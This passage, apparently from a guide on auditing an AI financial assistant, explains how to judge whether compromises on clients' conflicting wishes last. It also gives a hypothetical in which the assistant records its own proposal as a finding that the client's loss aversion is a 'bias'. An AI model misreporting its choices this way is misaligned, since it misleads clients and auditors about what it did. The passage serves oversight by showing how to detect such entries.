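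The number of clients who later reverse their decisions shows whether those decisions last, but it also depends on share prices. If the retailer's shares double, many clients who sold half will wish they hadn't, even if the compromise was sensible when they agreed to it. The auditor should therefore compare clients whose shares moved by similar amounts, and separately count those who say they misunderstood what they agreed to. A low number of reversals isn't always a good sign, since clients may leave a decision in place out of inertia.

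The last check is whether the system reports its own choice as a finding. Suppose the engineer's file reads, "Client's loss aversion identified as a bias; holding reduced." Nothing she said supports calling her loss aversion a bias. An accurate entry would read, "Client gave conflicting answers on 4 and 18 March. Assistant proposed selling half; client agreed. Exception ends 18 September." The auditor can search the records for words such as "bias", "irrational" and "true preference", and check what evidence supports each use. The auditor should also search what the assistant tells clients.
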